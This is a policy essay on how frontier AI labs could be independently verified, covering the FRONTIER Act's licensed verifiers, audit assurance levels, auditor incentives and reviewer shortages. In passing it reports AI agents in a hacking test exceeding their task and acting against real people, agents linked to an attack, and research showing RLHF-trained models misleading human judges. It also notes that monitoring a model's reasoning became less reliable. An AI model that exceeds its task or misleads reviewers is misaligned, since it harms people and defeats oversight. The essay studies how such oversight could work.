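The developers know more about frontier models than anyone else, and a shared body could pass on what one company learns from its mistakes to the rest. But the plan is weaker than the comparison with FINRA suggests. American law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises, so those firms can't stay in business without membership. An AI developer that disliked a ruling of the Standards Authority could leave unless Congress made membership compulsory. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules but objects to letting those who might benefit from weak oversight write them. It wants mandatory standards backed by government authority.

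### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short voluntary agreement that combines several of these verifiers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promises four layers: internal controls that monitor its models, a team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator who checks them again, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

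The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it nominally applies to research, but it does not require anyone to prove anything before starting. Auditors judge whether the controls work as the company intended, which is easier than judging whether they are good enough. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor or single testing method. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* says the accord also lacks penalties and a supervising agency, but welcomes the principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls.

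Trump called the accord morally binding. He also told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord's text provides for little mutual policing. Each company picks its own auditor and answers to its own board, and the only joint activity is a series of meetings to agree on standards.

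On 3 December the companies agreed that by the end of the year each would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes softer wording for the boards, whose committees "will aim" to meet by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan points out. The promise to hire them may still matter, because it gives auditing firms paying clients before any law does.

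### The FRONTIER Act's verifiers

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make outside checking a legal duty. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in July. Under the bill, an under secretary in the Commerce Department would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to assess AI developers.

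Only a "very large frontier developer" would need one, meaning a company that has trained, or started training, a model above the bill's computing threshold. Over the previous 36 months, the company and its affiliates must also have taken in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, needs only a yearly audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework, which it could pass even if the framework is weak.

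The revenue tests are better suited to regulating products than to regulating research. A laboratory could raise $12 billion from investors and spend all of it on training models. If it sold nothing, it would not count as large or very large, so it would not need an auditor or an IVO. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would still cover it, but no licensed outsider would be at the laboratory to warn of danger.

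An IVO must judge whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one of several kinds of incident. The bill's standard is looser than a fixed limit of 1 in 100,000, because it allows a larger risk if the expected benefits are large enough. A private firm must also weigh possible cures against possible outbreaks, which is as much a political judgement as a technical one.

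The developer must give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else the assessment reasonably requires. It may impose security rules if they are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO must disclose any serious limit on what it saw. A developer that withholds access risks a court order and a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day. The smallest company covered spends about $9 million a day on AI, so the court order would probably be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

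The IVO reports at least every six months, and more often if it thinks the risk warrants it. Each report goes to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, which stops the developer from negotiating the findings before the government sees them. The developer then has 14 days to describe in writing how it will carry out the recommended corrections. The IVO has another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those plans are adequate. By day 30, the developer must send that opinion to the under secretary with a summary of the findings, and it must also publish a redacted report.

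If new information overturns an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to send a supplementary report. If it concludes that a model's poor safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of reaching that conclusion. OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until a week after the attack peaked, so a referral deadline would not have limited it.

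These duties cover a developer's internal use of its models as well as public releases, which is an advance on testing before sale. But they apply to the company's safety arrangements as a whole, not to each experiment. The bill does not require a favourable report before a training run begins, so the six-week run in the worked example could start and finish between two routine reports.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees the general approach as a strength because licensed verifiers can change their methods as the technology changes, whereas technical standards written into a statute would become outdated. He is right that the technology changes quickly. But flexible methods do not determine what happens when a verifier is unconvinced, and the bill is much weaker on that point.

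### Who has to prove what under the Act

| Step | Who has to show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing an IVO | The applicant shows that it is independent and its methods are adequate | No licence |
| Six-monthly assessment | The developer opens its records and the IVO judges its safeguards | The IVO reports its doubts; work continues |
| Provisional order to stop | The Commerce Secretary makes a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Work continues |
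| Hearing, if the developer asks for one | The Secretary shows that adequate evidence supports the order | Work can resume once the order lapses |
| Final order | The Secretary makes a written finding | Work can resume once the provisional order lapses |
| Court challenge to a final order | The developer shows that the order is arbitrary or unlawful | The order stands |
| Lawsuit against the IVO after a disaster | The victim proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence | The victim loses |

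Only the verifier has to prove its fitness before it starts work. A developer has to submit to assessment, but it does not have to pass. If the IVO's signed opinion finds the company's plans inadequate, the company can carry on without breaking any rule in the verification section. The under secretary must write regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which a determined official might use to close this gap. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, asks Congress to close it directly by giving the government ways to make companies fix known weaknesses early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent.

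Under the bill, work can continue unless the Secretary orders it to stop, which the Secretary "may" do but is not required to. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. It takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip both in an emergency. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. The Secretary bears the burden of proof at the hearing. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

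It is unclear how heavy this burden would be, because the House bill does not define "adequate evidence". In federal contracting rules, the phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is well short of "more likely true than not". The evidence also needs to show only a risk, not actual harm. An imminent catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending", and the underlying risk need only be foreseeable and material. In the case of the divided biologists, a bold Secretary could argue that a disputed chance of helping an amateur build a pathogen is already a material risk, while a cautious one could wait for the biologists to agree. The bill gives the doubters no way to force a decision.

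Once an order is final, evenly balanced evidence would probably count against the developer instead of in its favour, because a court may set the order aside only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. In exchange, the bill would stop every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a developer's work because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure.

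A licensed IVO would be immune from all claims for losses resulting from a catastrophic risk in a model it assessed, except claims for death or serious physical injury that it caused by wilful misconduct. A hospital that lost its computer systems could recover nothing from an IVO that had knowingly lied. Some protection may be justified, since a small firm that faced ruin over one mistaken judgement might refuse the work. But immunity this broad also covers carelessness, and it leaves the threat of losing a licence as almost the only incentive for verifiers to be honest.

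### What an audit can establish

Two audits with the same title can support very different conclusions. To show the difference, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much the auditor takes on trust.

At AAL-1, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. This is the best that outside assessors now achieve. An AAL-2 auditor sees more confidential material, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole organisation. AAL-3 demands more still, and at AAL-4 the auditor checks continuously and can rule out deception by the company about anything important.

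Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judge that neither of the top two levels is yet technically or organisationally possible. Several of the 48 authors work for bodies that evaluate AI models, which gives them an interest in more auditing, but the paper does not oversell current audits.

If a company's containment stopped forty attempts at harm and the company logged none of them, an AAL-1 auditor working from its summaries would find a spotless record. An AAL-2 auditor could interview engineers and read the raw records, and would have a fair chance of finding the forty attempts. If the company had deleted the records and coached the engineers, only an AAL-4 audit would be sure to catch the concealment. So a safety case for a very dangerous experiment currently has to assume that the developer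 is not hiding anything important, and no outsider can check that assumption. The access rights in the FRONTIER Act are roughly those of AAL-2.

Audits also become less reliable with age. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when any of them is no longer met. A model in training changes daily, so a finding about it might hold for only days. The FRONTIER Act's supplementary reports serve a similar purpose, but an IVO has to notice the change first.

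### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Even an auditor with full access may prefer not to find problems, because under most proposals the developer pays the auditor and can replace it the next year. Defenders of private auditing reply that an audit firm depends on its reputation for business, so it won't lie for a client. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested whether reputation was enough to keep auditors honest.

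Gujarat already required polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state pollution board. The factories chose and paid the auditors. Working with the board, the researchers randomly moved 233 of 473 factories to a different system, while the other 240 kept the existing one.

In the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so factories could not choose their own. The auditor's fee was fixed in advance and came from a central pool. Technicians then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

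Under the old system, the audits were close to worthless. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. Many of the readings auditors reported were just under the limit. Even if every factory they flagged was a real offender, out of every 100 factories, 52 of the 93 with clean reports were also over the limit. A clean report therefore lowered the chance that a factory was an offender by at most three percentage points, from 59 per cent to 56 per cent.

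Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Some auditing firms worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the new one, which suggests that the incentives caused the false reports, rather than a few dishonest firms.

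The trial is strong evidence that reputation alone doesn't keep privately paid verifiers honest. It is equally strong evidence that private verifiers can report honestly under better rules, since the honest reports also came from private firms. It doesn't show which rule mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together.

An AI safety case is also harder to check than soot from a chimney, which a technician can measure again and compare with the auditor's figure. Parts of a safety case can be checked this way. For example, a second team could repeat a test of how many of 300 planted attempts a monitor catches. But whether a company's safeguards are adequate overall is a matter of judgement, and two honest verifiers might disagree. Back-checks would therefore catch false results more easily than excessive optimism.

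### How Boeing certified the 737 MAX

Evaluators who work inside the company also have a precedent. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected Boeing employees check and approve designs on its behalf. They know the aircraft and can see the engineering as it happens, but Boeing pays them.

In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated it was too high. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its investigation in September 2020 as *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*.

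Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to such a fault within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to react and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this, but it found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had just extended MCAS to work at low speeds. In an internal survey that year, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

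American aviation had an excellent safety record under delegation for decades before the 737 MAX. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees to do all the work itself. Delegates probably serve well enough when nobody has much at stake in their answer. But with the 737 MAX, Boeing was racing Airbus, its main competitor, and had promised airlines that their pilots would need no simulator training for it. People whom a frontier developer employs to find reasons for delay face similar pressure from its schedule.

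An IVO would be a separate company, so its staff would have more protection than Boeing's representatives had. Evaluators inside AI companies would have about as much protection as Boeing's representatives did, unless an outside body paid them and only that body could dismiss them. In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA a say over which individuals may act on its behalf at large manufacturers and created penalties for pressuring them. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to pressure these representatives, but the manufacturer still pays their salaries.

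### Which of the trial's safeguards the bill contains

The FRONTIER Act does not provide for random assignment. A very large developer "shall retain" an IVO, so the company chooses its own. Fathom expects competition between IVOs to improve their methods. That might happen if developers wanted the verifier with the best methods, but factory owners in Gujarat also had a competitive market, and they evidently did not want accurate readings.

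The bill does not provide for central payment either. For the ordinary yearly audit, it bans payments that depend on the result and bars the developer and auditor from holding a financial interest in each other. The section on IVOs contains neither ban. It requires the under secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and to license only applicants who have shown their independence from the AI industry. Such rules can exclude a verifier whose owner holds shares in the developer, but verifiers will still want the developer's business the following year.

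The bill's nearest equivalent to a back-check is the under secretary's power to order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This could work well if the under secretary drew a fifth of all test results at random and had another licensed IVO repeat them, which would come close to the Gujarat design. But the bill doesn't require random selection or a minimum number of extra assessments, so the under secretary could also leave the power unused.

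The bill would penalise bad verifiers by revoking their licences, rather than paying verifiers for accuracy. The under secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on finding that models it verified fall short of acceptable protection, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This gives IVOs a good incentive to put doubts in writing, but it works only if someone finds the shortfall, which makes the optional back-checks more important. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office to report to Congress every year on whether the IVOs were really independent.

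Developers could object that random assignment would make them reveal their most valuable secrets to a firm they had not chosen. Companies in other industries already do this with government inspectors, and drawing only from IVOs with suitable security would limit the risk, provided there were several of them. Central payment would be easier, because the bill already has the under secretary collect a registration fee from large developers, and Congress could fund the assessments with a similar fee.

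Congress has time to make such changes, because the bill has not moved far. H.R. 9925 is pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, with a further referral to the science committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing in November and a full House vote on a combined package in December. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

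Trahan is already rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would leave stricter state laws in force, widen incident reporting and require audits where AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. None of the reported changes affects who chooses or pays the verifier.

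## Are there enough qualified reviewers, and can they keep up?

The Gujarat researchers could assign auditors at random and repeat their measurements because the state had plenty of auditors. Few people could do this work for frontier AI. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them, and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

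### Who does the checking now

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, is the best-funded public evaluator. It has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models, or roughly one a month, according to the government department that runs it (DSIT, 2026). Mint's *AI oversight* puts its yearly budget at about £66 million. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

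The institute's testers are good at finding faults. In May, The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they examined, and had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. But companies do not tell the institute how they train their top models, so it could not judge a safety case for a training run without much more information than it gets now. It can't insist on seeing the finished model either. It depends on the companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Anthropic withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute before release, as Martino Lena (2026) recounts in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*.

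The institute pays staff below the senior ranks up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there, and some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they do not plan to stay.

A single strong evaluator can also be unavailable for weeks. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone well beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most testing only around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If developers had needed the institute's approval to proceed, the pause would have delayed anyone waiting for a cyber assessment.

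The American centre is much smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). A developer that only just met the FRONTIER Act's spending test for "very large" companies would spend $10 million on AI every 26 hours.

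IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the centre's working budget for 2026 at about $15 million, including a government loan. It estimates that a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year, and one able to carry out all its tasks under the government's AI Action Plan would need $84 million. The administration requested $27 million for 2027. Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a separate bill to give the centre a basis in law, told a hearing in July that it would need closer to $100 million, although his bill provides $20 million (both figures are in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

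The centre has also lost two directors in 2026. The White House forced out Collin Burns in April, days after he started, when it realised he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Burns's dismissal shows how hard it is to find a reviewer everyone accepts, because most people who have built frontier models did so at the companies the centre assesses.

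Reports conflict on whether the centre's staff could work at all in mid-2026. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter post by a former White House official, says they were "reportedly" under a stop-work order for much of the period after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, and could not even talk to other agencies. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, citing people familiar with the matter, says officials told the centre to stop publishing but that it was still evaluating models and coordinating with agencies. The newsletter repeats other people's reporting, so the halt to publication is much better established than a halt to all work.

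The centre still had not resumed publishing by November. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some people hope the move will bring the centre influence and money. Critics told the Associated Press that it could let politicians alter or suppress the centre's findings, which outsiders would have trouble noticing while the centre publishes nothing.

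The European Union's AI Office has legal powers that the British and American bodies lack. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But its staff is small for the job: in 2025 the European Commission said the whole office had just over 125 people, including lawyers, economists and administrators.

METR, a private evaluator, gets early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and computing credits from the companies it works with. Hatheway admires its work but says METR cannot do the job alone. She proposes a network of institutes at universities and non-profits with their own computers and stable funding. These institutes would depend less on the companies but would still need them to provide access to their models.

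### How long nuclear regulators take

Nuclear regulators have long reviewed safety cases, and they do it slowly. NuScale Power, an American company with a design for a small reactor, says it spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labour preparing its application. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted the application for review in March 2017 and finished its safety evaluation in August 2020, nearly three and a half years later. NuScale says the first phase alone took the regulator more than 115,000 hours, which is about $31 million at the roughly $270 an hour the NRC then charged applicants.

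Britain's generic design assessment examines a reactor design separately from any specific site. The UK HPR1000, a Chinese design, entered the process in January 2017 and won approval in February 2022. The Office for Nuclear Regulation bills the designer for its inspectors' time.

AI developers work much faster than this. Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new flagship that month. If a review as long as NuScale's had begun in mid-2023, it would be ending about now, and the model it assessed would be of GPT-4's generation.

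The comparison is a little unfair, because a reactor runs for decades and a few years of checking are a small part of its life. Successive AI models also have a lot in common, so reviewers would not start from nothing each time. But the NRC was examining a water-cooled reactor, a type engineers have understood for half a century. AI reviewers would have less time to examine systems that even their makers do not fully understand.

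### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose there are eight frontier developers, and each makes six decisions a year that need outside approval, such as starting a major training run or letting employees use a new model. Each review takes 30 reviewer-weeks (five people working for six weeks, say), and a reviewer works 44 weeks a year. The number of full-time reviewers needed is:

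8 × 6 × 30 ÷ 44 ≈ 33

If the rule covers every substantial training run and each developer does 50 a year, the number of reviewers needed rises to about 270. The table shows other cases, with costs based on IFP's figure of about $350,000 a year per technical employee, including overheads.

| Assumption | Reviewers | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 33 | $11 million |
| 16 developers instead of 8 | 65 | $23 million |
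| 60 reviewer-weeks per review | 65 | $23 million |
| 50 approvals per developer | 273 | $95 million |
| 50 approvals, of which 44 need only 3 reviewer-weeks | 57 | $20 million |
| 6 approvals, each as long as NuScale's first phase | 3,100 | $1.1 billion |

The starting case of 33 reviewers looks manageable, since Britain's institute already has three times that many technical staff, although they also do research. But the 33 reviewers would cost more than CAISSI's entire allocation.

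Doubling any one of the first three numbers in the formula doubles the answer, so the number that could change most matters most. There might be twice as many developers, but probably not ten times as many. The number of approvals could easily grow eightfold, depending on what the law counts as a separate run. The time per review could vary even more, as the NuScale row shows, though nobody proposes spending 115,000 hours on each AI model.

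These two numbers also affect each other. The fiftieth run of the year will often be much like the forty-ninth, and checking it should take far less than 30 weeks. If six runs get a full review and the rest get three reviewer-weeks each, the number of reviewers needed falls from 273 to 57. So a law covering many training runs can be staffed if reviewers can safely reuse earlier work, but probably not otherwise.

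These figures hold only if work arrives evenly through the year, which it won't if companies release models in response to their rivals' releases. If all eight developers submitted a safety case in the same week, 33 reviewers would need more than seven weeks to review them all. A regulator that wanted shorter queues would have to employ reviewers who are idle some of the time.

Reviewers also need computing power. In July the British institute warned that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). IFP's estimate for the American centre puts computing at only 8 per cent of staff and overhead costs. If the British institute is right, that could be much too low, and a well-staffed reviewer might still pass a dangerous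 model because it could not afford a more expensive test.

### Paying for reviewers and finding them

Funding the reviewers is the easier part of the problem. If eight developers split the $95 million cost of 273 reviewers, each would pay about $12 million, less than half a per cent of what the smallest "very large" developer spends on AI in a year. The NRC already charges its applicants this way. The registration fee in the US House of Representatives' bill could not pay for the reviewers, because it covers only the cost of running the register.

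Fees alone do not let a government pay market salaries. IFP bases its estimates on a salary of $195,200, at the top of the ordinary federal scale, and says the centre would need special pay authority to hire senior researchers. Private verifiers can pay what they like, but they would hire from the same small group of people, and some of their best recruits would probably come from the public institutes.

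Secondment brings in people who would not take a permanent government job. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the July hearing that he wanted experts to come for "tours of duty". IFP calls temporary loans of staff, including from other agencies, a stopgap that would not be enough even for its minimal version of the centre.

Companies employ the people who know the models best and could lend many more of them, but a reviewer on loan may hope to return to the company under review. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the British institute, dealt with his conflict of interest by selling his stake in Anthropic, whose value has since risen enormously. Few regulators could ask that of every recruit. They could more easily bar reviewers on loan from assessing their own employer, but a reviewer from a rival company might have reasons to be too harsh, or might learn secrets useful to that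 rival.

### Fewer reviews, or continuous ones

A regulator could save reviewers the most work by requiring a full review only when a developer uses much more computing power, introduces a new kind of training task or gives a model access to new systems. Training runs that stay within an approved safety case would need a short check or none.

A run may look routine and still go wrong, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. A narrow trigger for review is therefore safer when the developer must also report test results during the run and get a new review if those results drift, even if nothing on the original list of triggers has changed.

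Continuous review takes this further by permanently placing evaluators at each developer. Four people at each of eight developers would make 32, almost the same as the starting case. Each team of four would have 176 working weeks a year, enough for about three and a half reviewer-weeks on each of 50 runs. They also wouldn't have to relearn the company's systems for each run. Hungary has proposed something similar for the EU, with European safety teams working inside frontier developers.

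This looks like the best use of scarce reviewers, at least for runs that resemble earlier ones. But the evaluators would have to rotate, as inspectors at nuclear plants do, and each rotation would lose some of the knowledge that made the arrangement efficient. Four people also can't cover every specialty, so biologists and security experts would still have to travel between companies.

Martino Lena doubts that adding evaluators will be enough, because they still judge companies by standards the companies chose. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. That is a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it, but another company might choose differently. She wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points at which developers make such choices and have them explain what they chose at each one. Reviewers could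 then compare companies and spot outliers more quickly.

### Can AI do some of the checking?

Much of a reviewer's work is reading. IFP notes that evaluators must read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to check whether it found an answer by brute force, or failed only because the question was flawed. The AI Security Institute has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow what an AI agent did, pick out what needs closer study and check their interpretation against the transcript. Evaluators who use tools like this still make the judgement themselves.

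An experiment at OpenAI suggests that a small team could check a lot more material with AI's help. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review the same code, though it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms. The result may not carry over to safety arguments, because a bug is easier to confirm than a flaw in an argument that monitors will catch a deceptive model.

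In another experiment from the same year, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and then asked people to judge their answers under time pressure. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. This is a reason for caution, because a hurried reviewer who relies on an AI summary of a safety case is in much the same position as those judges.

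Both experiments used models that are now old. Newer models are far more capable, so they should be better at finding mistakes, but their own mistakes could also be harder to spot. As Martino Lena notes, OpenAI reported that monitoring GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. An AI checker that reads the model's reasoning would have the same trouble.

Independence is another difficulty, because the companies under review make the best checking models. A verifier could use one company's model to examine another's safety case, but models trained on similar data may miss the same errors. Back-checks would help here too: a regulator could plant known errors in old safety cases, measure how many an AI checker finds, and repeat the test whenever the checker or the kind of case changes. The regulator would then know how far to trust the checker on known kinds of error, but not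 on errors that nobody has thought of.

Faster checking may not shorten the queue for long, either, because AI that helps a reviewer read a safety case in a day can also help a developer design and run more experiments and write longer safety cases. For now, AI is most useful for cutting the time spent on repeat reviews. The difference between needing 273 reviewers and needing 57 depends on the assumption that repeat reviews take less time.

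### What the FRONTIER Act does about a shortage

Unusually, the bill addresses the shortage of reviewers by delaying its main duty until one is available. A very large developer must hire a licensed verifier, or IVO, within a year after the government first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement". A company that reaches the size threshold later gets at least 90 days to hire one. The under secretary must write the licensing rules within 180 days of the bill becoming law, but has no deadline for granting a licence.

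Under the bill, if no qualified verifier applies, the duty never begins and developers carry on without one. A developer that dislikes scrutiny therefore gains from a shortage, and could prolong it by hiring the people who might have founded an IVO. Not every developer would want to, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money. Under a true proof requirement, the same shortage would stop the research, because a company without a reviewer could not get permission. Companies would then have a strong reason to press for more reviewers and help pay for them.

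Even without such obstruction, the first assessments might not come until about two years after enactment. If the under secretary took the full 180 days to issue the rules and licensed an IVO the same day, developers would have another year to hire one, and its first report could take six more months. The yearly audit of whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks does not depend on licensed verifiers and would start after one year.

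The condition could also trigger the requirement too early. The bill does not define "capacity", so one small IVO with room for a single client would apparently be enough to require every very large developer to have a verifier a year later. This would apply even if no other IVO had opened, and developers without a verifier would risk fines of up to $1 million a day. The under secretary would then be under pressure to license weaker applicants. IVOs may subcontract parts of their work to specialists, which would help, but several could rely on the same few experts, so the number of licences might overstate how much reviewing could be done in total.

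A better rule would make the duty depend on total capacity and set a date by which the government must supply reviewers itself if the market has not. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office to report to Congress every year on how many IVOs hold licences and whether they can meet demand, but it does not require anyone to act on the report.

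## Who checks research done by governments?

A shortage of verifiers would only delay the FRONTIER Act's checks on private developers, but much of the government's own AI work would never face those checks, because the US House of Representatives' bill excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Governments ran dangerous experiments on their own authority long before AI, and nuclear energy and particle physics provide decades of evidence on how well they check themselves.

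### Why courts seldom stop a government experiment

If a private laboratory threatens its neighbours, they can ask a court to stop it before anyone gets hurt, but they usually can't sue a US federal agency in this way. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, explains that sovereign immunity bars suits against the federal government unless it has consented to them. Congress consented to ordinary injury claims in 1946, but these claims can win only money, and only after the harm has happened. They also fail if they challenge a decision that involved policy judgement.

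Courts read that exception broadly. In 1987 a federal appeals court used it to reject claims for radiation injuries from open-air nuclear weapons tests. The judges treated safety decisions as part of the policy of testing and feared that reviewing them would hamper future tests. In 2012 another appeals court applied the exception to a government employee who had winched the door of a bombed car while a police technician was leaning inside.

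Environmental law allows a little more checking. An agency must publish a statement of the likely harm before a major project, and a court can check that the agency took a "hard look" at the risks, but it can't reject the project as too dangerous. If the project is secret, outsiders may not know they have anything to sue over, and they can't read the safety argument to look for mistakes.

NASA's Cassini mission to Saturn shows how an agency can misjudge its own work. The spacecraft carried plutonium for power and was due to fly past Earth in 1999. NASA put the chance of an accidental re-entry below one in a million, and its calculation gave software errors a probability of 3 in a trillion. Its figures implied about 5,000 cancer deaths if the spacecraft did re-enter, while outside scientists' estimates ran from 200,000 to 40 million deaths. A group in Hawaii sued to stop the launch and lost,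 because the judge could rule only on whether NASA had considered the risks.

Cassini passed Earth safely. Weeks later NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because some software used English units instead of metric ones. One accident doesn't prove that Cassini was dangerous, but no organisation that makes such mistakes can justify a figure of 3 in a trillion.

### Two systems for nuclear safety

A company that wants to run a power reactor in the United States must first persuade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that it will be safe. The NRC neither owns the reactor nor needs its electricity. The Department of Energy's contractors must also prove safety first, but they prove it to the department, which is also their customer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a contractor may not start operating a new nuclear facility until the department has approved its "safety basis", the documents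 that analyse the hazards and set the controls. Facilities that fall below the regulation's hazard categories are exempt from this requirement.

This division goes back to 1946, when Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission and let it write the safety rules for its own activities. In 1974 Congress split up the commission. The NRC took over regulating commercial nuclear power. The research side, which became the Department of Energy three years later, kept the right to regulate itself, with a few exceptions such as demonstration reactors run for commercial use. According to Johnson, the department and its predecessors buried radioactive waste in cardboard boxes and injected unwitting people with plutonium under this arrangement, among other things. In the 1990s some members of Congress proposed giving the NRC authority over the department's facilities. An NRC task force agreed that this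 would remove a conflict of interest, but the effort stalled.

Congress had chosen a milder remedy in 1988 by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which is supposed to have five expert members. Its staff review work at the Energy Department's weapons and clean-up sites, and some are based there permanently. The board cannot give orders. The energy secretary must publicly accept or reject its formal recommendations, as the trade publication ExchangeMonitor explained in 2018.

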